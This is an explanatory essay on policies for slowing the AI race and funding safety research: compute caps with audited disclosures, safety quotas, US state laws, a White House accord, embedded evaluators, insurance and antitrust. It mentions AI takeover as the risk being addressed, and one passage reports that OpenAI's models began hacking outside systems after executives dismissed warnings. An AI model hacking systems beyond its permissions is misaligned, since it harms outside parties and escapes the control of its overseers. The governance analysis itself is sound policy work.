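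Laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute have a similar weakness. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that vague counting rules let companies game such thresholds. They propose seven accounting principles meant to prevent this without discouraging responsible work. For example, if compute spent on safety tests counted towards a threshold, a developer just below it would have a reason to test less.

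Even a perfect definition of safety research wouldn't stop a company from meeting a quota with useless work, such as running the same evaluation a thousand times. Gan describes the AI Futures Project's version as a minimum share for *transparent* safety research. If outsiders can read the results, they can judge whether the work was worth doing, and rivals can use it. But some safety findings also help people who want to misuse AI.

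### Limiting capability research instead

A quota pays for safety but leaves the reward for arriving first. A cap on capability research acts on the race itself, provided that it binds every company. Dean and Larsen, writing for the AI Futures Project, describe how one could work:

1. Each company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and the model or data it used. If an AI agent launched the job, the log identifies the agent.
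2. The company converts its different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities at all counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes around 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use.
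4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Companies or a government could set the cap if they had reliable figures. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute, other research rises from 4% to 11%, and most of the rest goes to customers. Safety research could almost triple without a quota, but the company would not have to use the freed compute for it.

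Checking a random sample for relabelling takes little effort. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capability work were capability research, a sample of 30 would contain at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Somebody would still have to recognise from the project's description that it was capability research.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that could follow once AI automates AI research. Gan's equations give a similar answer for a slightly different quantity, the length of the takeoff. The same cap would add seven months if companies started with 50% of their compute in capability research, and nine if they started with 64%. Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too short to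 prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

In Gan's race model, capping every company's capability research at 25% of its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%, and a 10% cap lowers it to 52%. A 25% safety quota lowers it to 54%, about the same as the 10% cap. The model assumes that no company cheats on the caps and that all compute counted toward the quota goes to real safety research.

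Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. A company could run capability research on chips outside the audit or classify it as something else. Either could happen without a deliberate lie, as teams drift towards whatever the auditors don't count. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%. With Gan's square root, it would advance up to 18% faster than an honest rival with the same compute.

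Hidden compute would undermine other rules too. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) considers a rule making companies wait before using a new model internally, like the one Amodei proposes for the industry. An auditor would have to check that no internal job was running the model, and that nobody was doing AI research through the version sold to customers and bringing the results back. Lifland also warns that if a rule delayed only training runs, progress could jump when training resumed.

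*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the split between training and serving customers, reveal too little to catch covert development, and that verifiers need evidence about individual jobs. The paper considers two hostile states with the best hackers in the world, a much harder problem than auditing a domestic company. Dean and Larsen's logs do cover individual jobs, but the company keeps the logs itself.

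The think tank IFP proposes slowing AI only if companies cross set risk thresholds for automated AI research. They would then get incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into new applications. This keeps the benefits of faster progress if the danger never appears. But it only works if someone can tell when a company has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic found its own capability thresholds blurrier than it had expected.

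### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers. The trade publication The Paypers summarised them in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* in July.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Minimum spending on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
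| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None listed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None listed |

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in a framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework. A company could do both while devoting 1% of its resources to safety. The summaries of the New York and Illinois laws contain no spending requirement.

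These laws mainly address broken promises and hidden accidents. If OpenAI had put its 20% pledge in a framework under SB 53, missing it might have been illegal. But each company writes its own framework, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from giving up its promise to pause. It would only have required an explanation, which Anthropic gave anyway.

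The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents. The incident reports may be more useful than the penalties, because a regulator who sees near misses at every company can spot a pattern that no single company would notice.

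### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page voluntary pact. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
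- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that reviews the results

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves room for later laws. The accord sets no penalties. Trump's AI task force has since met the six companies and added deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

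The board committee addresses a real weakness, which is that executives can ignore internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI had already recognised the danger. Their warnings would be harder to ignore if they also went to directors who didn't run the product. Similarly, NASA's senior officials might have postponed the Challenger launch if they had heard the engineers' objections. A dated report to the board would also be good evidence of whether a later accident was an outer-loop failure.

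Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still choose how fast it develops AI, and it gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still make safety research more productive, but in Gan's model the companies would respond by speeding up, which would undo 26% to 34% of the benefit. Turning the four layers into law would still let each company choose its own speed.

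This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions. In Gan's model, no auditor can stop a training run, and no company slows down because it learns that its rivals have. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down for that reason, so the accord could make restraint easier if auditors shared what they found. As Gan notes, though, the accord doesn't require auditors to publish anything.

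It may also matter who hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013). Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second inspection. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Under the accord, AI companies will hire their own auditors. The accord also has no equivalent of the factories' legal emissions limit, which an honest report could show they had broken.

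### Evaluators inside the companies

Only a company has the records of what it knew and when, and outside evaluators can help with this problem. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

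OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Delaying an evaluator's report could matter more than redacting it. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a company has left a tested fix out of a model it plans to release in April. A report published in June would help to establish what went wrong, but it would come too late to affect the release. A narrow scope for the evaluation could also hide an outer-loop failure, since an evaluator who sees only the model can't find out whether managers cancelled the research that would have fixed it.

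Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report. METR also relies on Anthropic to continue the arrangement, which may make it reluctant to publish harsh criticism. Both programmes are too new to have much of a track record. It would be a useful sign if the evaluators published a report that embarrassed the company and still kept their access.

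### Liability and insurance

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have as much reason to prevent it as everyone else. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $1 trillion has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent $10 trillion in damage. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes.

Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer has its own money at stake and can set conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when this reduces harm. Insurers can fund safety research, inspect customers, and charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. However, an insured company has less to lose from an accident and so less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

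Insurance could also make safety work easier to defend inside a company, because a lower premium would appear in the accounts and an avoided accident would not. If the law required $50 billion of cover, and the insurer thought there was a 1% chance each year of having to pay it all, the premium would be at least $500 million a year. A new safeguard that halved the risk would save the company $250 million a year from the next renewal.

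Trout gives examples from other industries of insurers that enforced safety codes and funded research, and of others that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because market pressure already discourages faulty products to some extent. This fits the limits of Tsoy's model, in which businesses compete to have fewer accidents.

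Trout recommends requiring only the few leading AI developers to insure, and only against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers couldn't rely on a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the one company it covers. A mutual would have a reason to pay for research that no single company would fund, because the mutual would save on every member's claims.

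The weak point is pricing, because the premium won't fall if the insurer can't tell that a safeguard halves the risk. A few years without a catastrophe would be as uninformative as the shuttle's 24 successful flights. Insurance also can't cover the worst outcomes. Damage above the policy limit has no effect on the premium, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to make a claim. Trout's employer, a company in the AI insurance business, has an interest in such a requirement, although it didn't fund the study.

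### Sharing research without breaking competition law

Companies could also solve the public-good problem by doing safety research together. Felstead suggests that they could exchange alignment methods, test each other's models, report accidents to one another, pool compute for safety work, and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot they reported in 2025.

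Cooperation on safety can conflict with competition law, which exists to stop rivals from coordinating. Felstead identifies four ways such cooperation might look like a cartel: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information. Sharing a method that stops coding agents from cheating on tests should be fairly safe legally. Agreeing to hold back new models for six months is riskier because it restricts output, but this kind of agreement would also do most to slow a race.

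Gan points to US Department of Justice guidance under which joint research and standard-setting can qualify for the "rule of reason", where a court weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition instead of automatically treating the cooperation as illegal. But Gan also notes that the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

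Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Felstead argues that even a mistaken fear of prosecution can discourage cooperation, and proposes clearer guidance or new laws modelled on existing protections for joint research. Companies that don't want to help their rivals could also use the fear as an excuse. If Congress explicitly allowed companies to share safety methods and they still didn't, the law would not have been the main obstacle. A cap set by the government would avoid most of the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

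### Do the rules favour large companies or foreign rivals?

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the leading American companies are calling for caution just as cheaper Chinese models, whose parameters anyone can download, are taking away some of their commercial advantage. Rules can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. A $5 million audit would be a trivial expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

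Exempting small companies spares them the cost of audits. New York's requirements, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A compute cap could have a similar exemption without giving small companies much chance to overtake large ones. A company with a million chips and a 15% cap could still use 150,000 for capability research, while an exempt company with 100,000 chips couldn't match that even if it used them all. However, large companies might then exploit the outside-compute loophole by paying exempt ones to do their capability research.

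A rule can be good even if it serves the interests of a company that supports it, but that self-interest is a reason to check whom the rule restricts. Anthropic would lose very little from a ban on releasing model parameters, since it sells access to its models and keeps the parameters private. Its support for a cap on capability research would be better evidence of sincerity, because it would lose a great deal under one.

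The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. If only American companies slow down, Chinese developers could overtake them and might be less careful. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but Chinese developers also do their own research, and nobody knows how much their progress would slow.

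The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and Dean and Larsen expect their cap to delay American companies by about a year. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, the cap would erase the lead. If they slowed by half as much as American companies, about six months of it would remain. Smaller measures such as audits, incident reports and shared safety research shorten the lead little or not at all, so the objection barely applies to them, but they also do less to slow the race.
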